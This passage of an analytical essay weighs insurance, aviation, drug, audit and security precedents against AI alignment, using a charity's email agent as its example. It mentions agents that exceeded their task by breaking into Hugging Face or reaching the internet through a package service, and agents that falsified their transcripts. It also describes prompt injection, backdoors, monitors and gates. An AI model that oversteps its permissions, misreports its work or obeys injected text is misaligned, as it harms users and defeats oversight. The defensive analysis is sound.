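To show how unstable the average loss is, CSIS compares the C$812 that Air Canada owed over its chatbot's mistake with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. It attributes both to the same kind of failure, a system that confidently produces false content. This is doubtful, because the settlement concerned copyright, and another of CSIS's examples, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, was a fraud by criminals who used AI to imitate executives. An insurer that priced each kind of loss separately would face much narrower ranges. For a leaked donor list, it could reasonably start with the cost of earlier data breaches.

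The other reason, correlated loss, is more serious. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a thousand simultaneous losses caused by a fault at an AI provider.

Suppose an insurer covers $N = 10{,}000$ charities, each with a probability $p = 1\%$ of making a $100,000 claim in a given year. It should expect 100 claims, costing $10 million. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation of their number, a measure of how much it typically varies from year to year, is

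$$\sqrt{Np(1-p)} \approx 10$$

A premium of $1,500 per charity raises $15 million, enough for 150 claims, and would cover the losses in almost any year. Now suppose the charities all use the same model, so that any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$ between their claims. The standard deviation becomes

$$\sqrt{Np(1-p)\,\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big]}$$

With $\rho = 0.01$, the standard deviation rises from 10 claims to 100. This connection is weak, because if one charity makes a claim, the chance that another does rises only from 1% to about 2%. Yet claims could easily exceed 150 in a year. With $\rho = 1$, the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

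The expected cost is $10 million in all three cases. A long record of tests can establish $p$ fairly precisely without providing any information about $\rho$. Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem, because the correlated part of the variation grows in proportion to the number of customers.

Insurers and governments have dealt with correlated risks before without proof that the disaster could not happen. The US government took on part of the liability for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, and the British government backed a terrorism insurance pool in 1993. CSIS wants a similar federal scheme for catastrophic AI losses. It concedes that nuclear power was an easier case because there were about a hundred reactors at known sites under a single regulator, whereas thousands of firms have connected the same few AI models to millions of business processes.

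### The cover on sale

Some insurers already cover AI risk on statistical terms, which critics of training-based alignment might not expect. Munich Re has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. It agrees with the customer on an accuracy or error rate for a particular use, checks the evidence for that rate, and pays out if the system performs worse. In one case, Munich Re covered a mortgage-screening tool after evaluating it.

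CSIS describes several newer insurance products. Armilla covers poor performance and invented answers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. Beazley now bases cover partly on a customer's answers to questions about how it governs its AI. According to Tom's Hardware, Chubb covers some AI incidents but excludes events that could hit many customers at once. It therefore accepts a risk like $p$ but declines one like $\rho$.

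These products remain small and don't suit everyone. An AXA XL policy extension from 2024 covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT, so the charity would not be covered. The insurer can inspect the data and testing behind a customer's own model, but a customer who uses someone else's model has little evidence to provide. Developers also have trouble getting enough cover. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million, far less than the claims against it.

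An insurer's willingness to sell a policy is also poor evidence that a system is safe, because it shows only that the insurer expects the premium to cover the losses. CSIS cites a 2025 study by legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff, which found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make their customers more secure. If AI insurers do the same, the charity might find it easy to insure an agent that leaks.

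### Failure targets in aviation

Aviation authorities make the strictest demands. Under the certification rules for large aircraft in Europe and the United States, the worse the effect of a failure, the less likely it must be:

| Effect of the failure | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: smaller safety margins, discomfort or some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
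| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

A single fault must also never be enough to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is. This is probably the closest thing to an absolute requirement in this area, since the other limits are probabilities. The charity's insurer could take the same approach by tolerating one misaddressed letter in 1,000, requiring a far lower error rate for bank details, and insisting that no single mistake by the agent can release the whole database.

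Authorities don't require an airliner's software to demonstrate the one-in-a-billion figure, though people often cite it as if they did. They know that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate it, as Butler and Finelli showed. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures come from design mistakes, so authorities ask developers for a disciplined process instead of a failure rate. The usual standard, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels according to the harm a failure could do. The developer must meet 71 objectives at the highest level and 26 at the second lowest. Most of these concern plans, reviews, tests and records that connect each requirement to the code that carries it out.

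No particular group of a neural network's parameters corresponds to a requirement, so engineers cannot trace each requirement to the part of the network that implements it. In a 2024 concept paper, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed a replacement called learning assurance. It aims to build confidence in the system by controlling the learning process, including whether the training data are correct and representative of the conditions the system will meet. The designer also has to define those conditions. For example, a camera system that guides landings might be intended only for certain runways in daylight.

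EASA's paper covers machine learning systems that assist a person (Level 1) or share the work with one (Level 2). Level 2 includes systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight. The paper leaves Level 3, "advanced automation", and large language models for later guidance. It is not definitive guidance even for the systems it covers, and following it does not ensure approval. EASA planned to turn it into formal rules.

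EASA, like SR 26-2, has therefore not refused an autonomous language model. But EASA observes that the need to meet its standards has pushed some applicants back towards systems based on explicit knowledge. This is better evidence for the critics than the paper's scope, because it shows a strict institution steering developers away from learned systems without banning such systems.

EASA also lists "absence of 'unintended behaviour'" among the challenges its guidelines address. Read literally, this is an absence claim. If it were made about a language model, it would face Seth and Sankarapu's objection that clean tests cannot prove absence. The aim is more reasonable for a small network that recognises runways, because its designers can specify in advance what inputs it might receive and what it is allowed to do.

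### Medicines that nobody fully understands

Drug regulation is the best precedent for empirical alignment. Regulators judge a medicine mainly by what happens to the people who take it, and they don't insist on knowing how it works. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, and people have used paracetamol for even longer, yet scientists still disagree about how each drug works. The official US information for many drugs lists the mechanism as unknown.

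Since 1962, US law has required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that a new drug works. Researchers usually assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment, so any large difference between the groups must come from the drug or chance. By the usual convention, a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial in one trial. Regulators have traditionally wanted two successful trials, and an ineffective drug has about a one in 1,600 chance of passing both. This is a high standard, but some ineffective drugs will still meet it.

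Trials are much weaker evidence about rare harms. International guidelines suggest giving a drug intended for long-term use to about 1,500 people before approval. By the rule of three, if none of them suffers a particular injury, the true rate could still be one in 500. Regulators therefore collect reports after approval and can restrict or withdraw the drug. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its US approval, when a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

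The charity could run a similar trial. For a year, it would send a random half of its 50,000 emails to the agent and the other half to staff, and reviewers who don't know who handled each email would look for disclosures. If staff made 25 disclosures and the agent made 10, there would be less than a 1% chance of seeing so large a difference in the agent's favour if the two were equally careful. The result would support using the agent for ordinary mail, even without a theory of how it works.

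But evidence about a drug stays valid for longer than evidence about an AI model, for three reasons. The tablets on sale have the same chemistry as those in the trial, while the charity's developer may replace the model within months. A model with evaluation awareness might recognise a test and behave differently, which a drug cannot do. People also search for prompts that make models behave harmfully, and tablets face no equivalent attack. An AI regulator who adopted the drug approval process would have to require a fixed version, tests that closely resemble real use and attempts by skilled attackers to make the model misbehave. Even then, the approval would have to lapse when the model changed.

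### What refusals and exclusions prove

The decisions about AI can now be sorted by how much they support the claim that institutions demand guarantees.

| Decision | Type | Position it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic's decision not to cover language models | Refusal | The customer must look elsewhere |
| Berkley's exclusion | Refusal of some claims | Other policies may still cover AI |
| ISO exclusions | Option to refuse | Each insurer decides whether to use them |
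| SR 26-2 | Outside scope | Banks may use generative AI with their own controls |
| EASA's Level 3 | Outside scope for now | Authorities have not yet set the terms |
| OCC framework | Conditional acceptance | Controls depend on the possible harm |
| Munich Re's aiSure | Conditional acceptance | The policy pays if an agreed error rate is exceeded |

The insurers' refusals are the only direct evidence for the claim, and they are not strong evidence. Insurers say they lack data, cannot see how customers use AI and cannot absorb many losses at once. A suitable proven guarantee might answer Mosaic's objection to unpredictable output, but Munich Re's policy shows that an agreed error rate can be enough to insure a narrower system.

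An insurer's refusal can still affect the charity more than the reasons for it justify. CSIS argues that an activity a business cannot insure is effectively prohibited, because customers and partners often insist on proof of insurance. The charity's trustees might take the same view and switch off the agent even though no regulator had objected. Critics are therefore right that training has not yet satisfied some institutions, but they would be wrong to infer that only a guarantee would.

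### Fallible people under licence

Advocates of empirical alignment can also point out that institutions already entrust people with dangerous work. An accountant passes exams that cover a small part of the job, works under supervision and receives a licence. Institutions rely on references, audits, insurance and the threat of losing the licence. Nobody proves that the accountant will never embezzle, and regulators don't demand evidence that the accountant has no hidden objective.

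This is a good answer to anyone who thinks institutions always require an absence claim, but a weaker argument for treating an AI agent like an accountant, because much of the confidence in a licence comes from long experience of people. An examiner knows that someone who can apply a difficult tax rule will also understand that a stranger's email is not proof of identity. An AI's success at a hard task is less reliable evidence that it can do an easier one. Kelly and colleagues found that leading models could solve simple puzzles and then fail on close variants of them. Exams are also less informative for an agent that can write to anyone about anything, because its range of work is not bounded.

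Institutions can set a range where none exists naturally. The OCC suggests recording an agent's permitted uses, EASA wants designers to define operating conditions, and Munich Re insures a particular use. But a written limit does not stop an agent from exceeding it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had identified the attack as outside their task. The charity's agent also has to read whatever strangers send, so nobody can define its inputs as precisely as the approach to a runway. Its actions are easier to limit, by controlling which files it can open and whom it can write to.

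Liability also works differently. Fear of a ruined career gives an accountant a reason to be careful, but a model has no career to lose, so the incentive must fall on the company that trains it. That company could fix the fault, but current contracts make it bear little of the cost. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the charity pays $200 a month, it could recover at most $2,400, even if a leak cost it $100,000. OpenAI and other large providers make an exception for intellectual property claims, but that doesn't cover the charity's main risk.

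That is a serious defect in the comparison, but legislators could correct it by changing who pays. Developers would then have a stronger reason to find failures, without having to prove that none exist.

### Copies that fail together

The hardest difference to remove is that thousands of organisations use the same model. A fraudster who deceives one charity's accountant has to start again with the next accountant, but an email that deceives one agent may also work on every other agent that uses the same model.

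People also make shared mistakes, since professionals who learned from the same textbook may repeat its errors. SR 26-2 warns banks about models that depend on common data, assumptions or methods. Drugs and aircraft are closer parallels to AI, since every tablet of Vioxx carried the same danger. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after the same flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Authorities around the world then grounded the whole fleet. Institutions evidently accept products whose copies can fail together, provided someone can detect the fault and withdraw them all.

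But withdrawal takes time, and AI agents can act very quickly. If a fraudster wrote to 10,000 charities in the same minute and a tenth of their agents complied, the fraudster would have 1,000 donor lists before the first charity raised the alarm. Testing the alarm at each charity separately would not reveal this weakness. Charities that had kept enough staff could stop using the model while the developer repaired it, but those that had replaced their staff with the agent would have to keep using it or leave their mail unanswered.

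An insurer can reduce this risk by limiting how many customers it covers who use the same model, and by asking developers to release updates to a few customers first. It can also offer better terms to charities whose agents cannot access the full donor list, because an email that deceived every agent would then expose only a few records at each charity.

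## Reproducible decisions and rules enforced outside the model

A charity that stops its agent from opening the full donor list has changed the software around the model, not the model itself. Two versions of the critique hold that some demands require deterministic software, which always does the same thing with the same input. One concerns the records that a court or auditor needs in order to review a decision, and the other concerns prohibitions.

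### The argument from the record

In *Why Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence Cannot Be Audit Grade*, Kumar starts from what a reviewer should be able to do with a past decision: reproduce it, verify how the system reached it, and challenge it using only the information that existed at the time. Kumar argues that all of this depends on record-determinism. If $D$ is the decision and $R$ the preserved record, the requirement can be written in the notation of information theory as

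$$H(D \mid R) = 0$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the decision, in bits, that remains for someone who has the record.

Suppose the charity keeps the donor's email, the agent's instructions and the refund policy, and the agent refuses the refund 90% of the time when given these inputs. That leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the agent's decision. One rerun in ten would grant the refund, and nothing in the record explains why this donor was refused. Better training might raise the refusal rate to 99.9%, which would cut the uncertainty to about 0.01 bits but not to zero.

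Kumar allows randomness if the record fully captures it. To choose each token, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. If "refuse" covers the range from 0 to 0.9 and "grant" covers the rest, a draw of 0.95 always produces "grant". The charity could store these draws, or the seed used to compute them. A rerun would then make the same choices, with zero uncertainty.

This works only if the model assigns the same probabilities on the rerun, and commercial models often don't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a total can depend slightly on the order of addition. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change that order. A tiny difference can change which token the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token.

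*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested whether 14 commercial deployments of seven models gave consistent answers to identical requests. Each of 70 prompts asked whether the documents for a blood glucose meter met a particular requirement. Suzuki sent every prompt five times on each of two days, using the most deterministic settings the provider accepted. All 14 deployments gave differing answers to at least one repeated prompt, and 12 changed their verdict at least once. Through Anthropic's own interface, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 prompts within a day and the passages it cited on 23, so the cited evidence could change even when the verdict did not.

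Suzuki then ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, with software that keeps each calculation independent of other customers' requests. All 700 outputs over two days were identical. With that feature off and eight requests running at once, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts. The feature made the run 18% longer. Moving the complete system to another type of graphics chip still changed 34 of 776 verdicts, so the record must also include the hardware. Nobody outside Suzuki's company has reproduced these results.

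The charity rents its model and can't control any of this, but *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) offers a simpler option. It treats the model's answer as the one unpredictable input, saves it, and reruns the rest of the software around it. Saving the answer automatically meets Kumar's condition, because the record then contains the decision. The condition is less demanding than it sounds, since even a log entry reading "refused" would satisfy it.

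An auditor may want more than stored answers, which Suzuki considers weaker evidence because they cannot show that the approved system still produces them. But stored answers last longer than hosted models, which providers retire at a few months' notice. This matters for medical devices, whose manufacturers must keep technical documentation for at least ten years.

### What a replay leaves open

"What determinism does not give is correctness", Suzuki writes, since a faithful replay repeats any mistake. A replay also shows only that these inputs and settings lead to a refusal, not which of them mattered. To find out, someone has to change one input at a time and run the agent again, which is what *Causal Agent Replay* is designed for. If the agent grants the refund once the donor's age is removed from the file, a court learns that the age affected the refusal, which an exact replay could not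 have shown.

Reviewers also have to decide what counts as a match. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can reach the same decision through a different sequence of steps. The difference is harmless if the agent only looked up the same two facts in a different order, but it may have consulted different information. A rerun on today's donor records also tests something different from a rerun on the records as they stood on the day of the refusal.

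Asking the agent for its reasons is easier, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes the agent's own rationale as both the most detailed account available and the least reliable. The survey suggests having auditors replay a sample of decisions and report how often the replays match the originals and why some don't. A mismatch then needs an explanation but doesn't necessarily mean that the system has failed the audit. The rest of the record should come from sources the agent cannot change, a sensible precaution given that METR found agents falsifying parts of their transcripts.

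### Whether courts and auditors require replay

Nobody can replay a human decision. If an accountant had refused the refund, a court could not restore the accountant's state of mind and see whether the same refusal followed. It would read the correspondence and the policy, hear the accountant's explanation and decide whether the refusal was justified. Reviewers assess human decisions every day, and they could assess hardly any if they needed a record that uniquely determined the outcome. Kumar accepts that courts do not use the term "audit grade" but presents record-determinism as the requirement behind what they expect. That overstates what courts require when they judge people's decisions.

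It may still be reasonable to ask more of a machine. A lawyer can cross-examine the accountant, who risks punishment for lying, but an agent's account of its own reasons is poor evidence, so a court has grounds for wanting better documents when an agent made the decision. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes a more moderate version of the argument, that nobody can determine whether an agent complied with the rules, or who was responsible, unless the system preserves trustworthy evidence of what it did. That standard requires good logs but not the ability to rerun the decision exactly.

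Guidance for accountants is also more tolerant than Kumar's argument suggests. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), published by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), asks firms that use generative AI in their own audits to have "appropriate confidence" in the quality of the output. How much confidence is appropriate depends on how the auditor will rely on the output. A firm may tolerate more faulty output from an AI tool if the audit as a whole becomes less risky. The FRC recommends using fixed rules alongside the model, such as a check that every answer cites its sources. Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna, who sat on a working group that contributed to the guidance, says in ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) that nobody can guarantee a tool will always give exactly the output required.

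COSO, a body sponsored by five accounting and finance associations, has separate advice for companies and charities that use AI in their own operations. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) describes generative AI as probabilistic, as the critics do. It advises organisations to treat the outputs as claims to validate, but does not tell them to stop using the technology.

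The closest match to Kumar's standard is a draft annex to the EU's rules for manufacturing medicines. Suzuki finds that existing regulations and guidance don't require identical output, but that the annex would cover only models "with a deterministic output" and would exclude language models from critical uses. The drafting group has since discussed admitting generative models according to their risk.

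### Commands and data in a single stream

Even a perfect record of a leak does not prevent it, so prohibitions need a different argument. Bhattarai and Vu, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, write that "probabilistic compliance is not compliance". Their concern is agents that read material from strangers, can open private data and can act on the outside world. The charity's agent does all three. Its owners want it to take commands only from the charity and to treat everything in incoming mail as data.

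Bhattarai and Vu offer a theorem to show that training alone cannot guarantee this separation. The theorem applies under two conditions:

- Trusted instructions and untrusted content reach the model in a single stream of tokens.
- The system decides which parts are commands using only the content of that stream and the model's own computation. No trusted component outside the model vouches for where each part came from.

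Under these conditions, they argue, there is always some outside text that the model will treat as a trusted instruction with non-zero probability.

In their proof sketch, a model without a trusted label has to infer from the text itself whether a passage is a command. A stranger who writes part of that text can imitate any feature the model relies on, so any boundary the model learns can be forged. Adding a second model as a guard doesn't help if the guard reads the same text. Well-designed databases avoid the problem by receiving commands and customers' data through separate channels, so they don't have to guess which is which.

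The sketch makes a good case against relying on training for a guarantee, but it is not a complete proof. A model could in principle learn to take commands only from the first part of the stream, where the charity's software puts its instructions and strangers cannot write. Bhattarai and Vu reply that position is only a statistical signal, which persuasive text can override. That may well be true of current models, but it is an empirical claim. The conclusion is also weak, because language models give almost every output a non-zero probability anyway. Behavior Expectation Bounds at least relates a prompt's length to its effect. Bhattarai and Vu's theorem gives no rate, so it does not distinguish an agent that obeys one fraudulent email in a trillion from one that obeys half of them. They say it does not imply that every agent will be compromised or that training never helps.

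Their slogan is too strong if taken literally, since ordinary security also depends on probabilities. A random guess at a 128-bit secret key has about one chance in $3 \times 10^{38}$ of being right, and nobody calls such a key non-compliant. But the key's owner knows how small that chance is, and if the method is sound, a clever guesser cannot do much better. The charity doesn't know how likely its agent is to obey a stranger, and a fraudster can raise that probability by experimenting. Bhattarai and Vu add that a 5% success rate for attackers is not reassuring when a single success can expose credentials.

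### A gate for every action

They propose to enforce prohibitions with a reference monitor, a small program outside the model that allows or refuses each action. The idea comes from a 1972 study for the US Air Force. According to the opinion piece *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* in The Next Web, the study set three requirements, none of which a language model meets: nobody can tamper with the monitor, every access goes through it, and it is small enough to verify completely.

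Bhattarai and Vu call their monitor a Command Gate. The model proposes an action by choosing from a fixed list and filling in the details, such as the recipient and text of an email. An ordinary program then computes

$$\sigma(\text{action}, \text{details}, \text{context}) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}$$

and separate software carries out the action only if the answer is "allow". The charity has to write the list and the rules itself, much like the record of permitted actions that the OCC suggests banks keep.

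If the program is correct and every action goes through it, no output from the model can cause a forbidden action. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it means that someone has to check a short program instead of billions of parameters. The program also doesn't have to detect fraud. Even if the false accountant convinces the model completely, the program will still block any attempt to send donor records to an outside address.

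The design also labels every piece of data, for example as "confidential", and the software blocks the data from reaching a less trusted destination unless someone releases it in a logged step. The part of the system that reads strangers' mail cannot carry out privileged actions, and the part that carries them out receives only labelled summaries and extracted details.

Such labels can be too strict. A thank-you letter has to mention the size of the gift, which is confidential, so a simple rule would block every letter. The charity would need an exception that lets donors see their own data. Bhattarai and Vu accept that gates are difficult to design and will occasionally block legitimate actions. They propose that future gates should wrongly block fewer than 5% of legitimate actions on typical tasks and reduce task success by less than 10%. Speed should be less of a problem, since Nian and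 colleagues found that checking each action beforehand and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

The hardest condition to meet may be that every action goes through the gate. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service that was only supposed to install software packages, so a gate on outgoing email would not have stopped them.

### What the protection costs

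CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, shows some of the drawbacks of enforcing rules outside the model. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a design in which one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan, while a second model reads the untrusted material but cannot use any tools. An interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the security policy before every use of a tool. If staff ask the charity's agent to deal with the day's refund requests, the first model has to plan the work without seeing any of the emails.

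These restrictions might make an agent less useful. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that performance remains comparable, but later measurements are less favourable. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 tasks that several agents had to complete together. With CaMeL protecting each agent, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points. Stronger models seem to lose less performance, but even their loss exceeds the target Bhattarai and Vu set for their own design.

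Developers of competing systems also report that CaMeL has major drawbacks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *CapLite* (2026) found that CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task, against 28,000 for an unprotected agent, and that 20 of 13,935 attacks still succeeded. These developers have an interest in making CaMeL look inefficient, but Peters-Gill and colleagues, who build on CaMeL, also found a substantial drawback.

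They also found a gap in its guarantee, which covers one agent at a time. When a protected agent passes text to another, the second may accept data from the first as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that a group of individually protected agents does not, in general, keep the guarantee. They restored it by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, which reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

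Their results without CaMeL are relevant to the case for training. In one test, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks, whereas 36% of them succeeded against the older GPT-4.1. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on GPT-5.5's failure rate against attacks like these. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attackers, who adapt to a model's defences, have had some success against every frontier model tested. By using CaMeL, the charity would therefore accept a definite loss of useful work in return for protection against a risk it cannot measure.

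### Evidence before action, penalties after it

A gate often needs facts as well as rules. For example, a refund is proper only if the gift arrived, the person asking is the donor, and the charity has not already paid the money back. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) observes in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* that institutions have long handled such questions without supervising anyone's thoughts. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration, whatever reasoning led to the prescription.

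Salfeld-Nebgen's system, which exists as a proof of concept, applies this practice to AI agents. For a refund it would work as follows:

1. The agent declares that it wants to pay the refund. A central hub gives the request a unique identifier and lists the evidence required.
2. The agent collects signed statements from independent sources, such as the charity's bank and a service that verifies identities. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot reuse it for another refund.
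3. The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed policy, refusing unless every condition is met.
4. The hub adds its decision and the evidence to a log in which later alterations would be detectable.

This would satisfy much of Kumar's demand without making the model deterministic. The agent's reasoning may be random, but the hub's decision follows from the recorded evidence, so an auditor could check the decision years later, even if the provider had retired the model. The donor who complained about a refusal would gain less, because an agent that decides against a refund never sends the hub a request. To cover these cases, the charity would have to route refusals through the hub as well.

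Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges the other limits. A signature proves that a source made a statement, but not that the statement is true. The hub cannot check whether the agent's request matches what its owner wanted, or whether the agent has split a harmful plan into steps that are each permitted. Collecting the evidence also takes time, so the method suits refunds better than thank-you letters.

Attestation controls an action before it happens, while Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, rely mainly on what happens afterwards. They propose a public set of rules, a monitor that watches agents' observable actions, and a "governance graph" that moves an offending agent between states such as active, warned, fined and suspended. If $u$ is the benefit an agent gets from an action and $S$ the penalty attached to it, the agent's net benefit is

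$$u' = u - S$$

A penalty larger than any gain from breaking a rule makes compliance the agent's best choice, whatever its private goals. Pierucci and colleagues think rules enforced this way are easier to verify than the agents. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs that might collude, but an auditor has to check the rules only once and then monitor each agent.

The calculation assumes that the monitor catches every violation. If it catches one in ten, the penalty must exceed ten times the gain. The agent must also respond to penalties, which is itself a trained tendency. If most failures are random, as Hägele and colleagues expect, a fine will not deter them. Suspension works on any agent, but only after the first offence, which is too late if that offence is leaking a donor list. The proposal seems better suited to agents that deal with one another repeatedly, and Pierucci and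 colleagues first applied it to pricing agents that might learn to collude. They present it as a complement to RLHF.

### Harm from permitted actions

Bhattarai and Vu concede that their design would not stop a user who is allowed to send email from sending harmful email. They distinguish authorisation security, which stops forbidden actions, from overall safety, which also covers harm done through permitted ones. They are optimistic that alignment can help with overall safety. The Next Web also calls alignment necessary, but considers it the wrong layer for answering an auditor's questions about who used a model and on what data.

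The charity's agent can do harm in many ways within its permissions. It could tell a grieving relative that a gift was never received, or refuse a valid refund. A gate can't recognise a cruel or misleading sentence, because that takes the kind of judgement that developers try to train. Even a flawless gate can guarantee only which actions the software performs, and proving anything about how those actions affect people is much harder.

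Staff could read everything that the gate cannot judge, but this becomes less reliable as the volume grows. The FRC lists reviewers' automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, among the risks of AI tools. If the agent writes 137 letters a day and almost all of them are fine, a tired employee may approve a bad one unread. Better training reduces the number of bad letters that reach this employee. It also reduces how often the gate has to block the agent. If the agent keeps proposing forbidden actions, the gate may prevent every leak, but the charity's mail will go unanswered.

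## Proof-based safety as the proposed alternative

Some researchers want to prove which actions an AI system's software will perform and that the consequences will stay within limits. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to demonstrate this before anyone relies on those systems, as makers of aircraft and medical devices must. They also argue that tests alone cannot demonstrate it.

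### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three components. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The verifier checks whether the system or one of its outputs satisfies the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

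The design needs a world model because many rules are about results. The same email can be harmless or disastrous depending on who reads it. If the charity's agent wanted to send a donor's bank details to the finance office, the system might work as follows:

1. The agent proposes the email but cannot send it.
2. The world model gives a list of everyone who could end up reading it.
3. The verifier compares this list with the specification, under which no outsider may read bank details.
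4. Ordinary software sends the email only if the verifier has produced a certificate.

While the system runs, a monitor compares events with the world model's predictions. If they differ, a simpler backup takes over. The charity's backup could hold all outgoing mail until staff review it.

The agent in this arrangement can be an ordinary trained model that nobody understands. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore let developers keep using training, but ask them to stop relying on it for the safety guarantee.

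Proponents of proof-based safety accept that tests find real failures, which developers can then fix, but object that passing the tests doesn't rule out other failures. For example, a malicious developer could plant a backdoor that is practically impossible to find without knowing its trigger. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. People may also change their behaviour after the tests. If drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them, a record of safe miles becomes weaker evidence that the cars are safe.

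The drivers' change of behaviour is a problem for proofs too, since a world model that left it out would also give the wrong answer. A proof avoids the limits of testing only if its world model is good enough.

### Grades of guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked, on scales of 0 to 5 for world models, 0 to 7 for specifications and 0 to 10 for verifiers.

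| Component | Lowest grade | An intermediate grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited (3) | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world (5) |
| Specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few properties (3) | Everything people might want, in every context (7) |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for inputs that cause failures (4) | A proof short enough for people to read and check (10) |

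The written principles of Constitutional AI fit grade 2 of the specification scale, the grade for rules in ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets. The charity's ban on sending out bank details could reach grade 3, because a programmer can write it as an exact rule. A strong guarantee needs a verifier of at least grade 8, at which testers know how much of the range of possible situations they have not tested.

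Despite the name, many of these guarantees are probabilities. A grade 9 verifier gives an upper limit on the chance of failure, and a proof that failure is impossible is the special case in which this limit is zero. Even that zero applies only inside the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that the agent will not break the specification during the next $n$ steps, and the world model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the chance of the agent keeping to the specification in the real world is then at least

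$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If each step is an hour and $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000, this comes to 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year. To promise 99% for a year, the charity would need an $\varepsilon$ of about one in 870,000. The proof does not establish that number, which has to come from experience with the model. By the rule of three, establishing it would take about 2.6 million hours without a failed prediction, or a year of observation at 300 similar charities. The charity might still prefer this to testing the agent, because a mail server is more predictable than a language model's response to fraudsters.

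### Bounding the probability of harm

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-author of the proposal, has worked on a verifier that calculates probabilities while the AI system runs. His article *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes tests before release as spot checks. Bengio would instead estimate the risk of each proposed action in its own context and block any action whose risk could be too high.

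The difficulty is that several explanations may fit what the system has seen so far. If $D$ is the data, $x$ the proposed action in its context and $\tau$ a possible explanation, the usual estimate of the probability of harm is an average over all the explanations:

$$\sum_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau)$$

Bengio and his co-authors look for a *cautious but plausible* explanation. In simplified form, they replace the average with the worst prediction among explanations that the data have not made too improbable:

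$$\max_{\tau\ \text{plausible}} P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau)$$

Suppose the new accountant who asks for the donor list is 99.5% likely to be genuine, in which case sending it has a 0.1% chance of doing harm. There is a 0.5% chance that the accountant is a fraudster, in which case the chance of harm is 95%. The average risk is about 0.6%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit on average risk would let the agent send the list. If the guardrail applied that limit to the cautious bound instead, it would block the list, because the bound is the 95% risk from a fraudster.

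The bound is valid only if the true explanation is among the plausible ones. If a criminal has taken over the real accountant's email account and the system doesn't consider that possibility, the bound could be far too low. But making the system consider more explanations makes it too cautious, because almost any request might come from a fraudster. Bengio lists this problem among the open questions.

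His experiments used toy problems in which a computer could calculate the probabilities exactly. For realistic problems, he expects to train neural networks to estimate these probabilities, and to make the estimates more accurate by using more computing power. But he acknowledges that the agent might then find inputs that fool the trained estimator. Until someone solves that problem, the guarantee would depend partly on the kind of training it was supposed to back up.

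### Too many parameters to reason about

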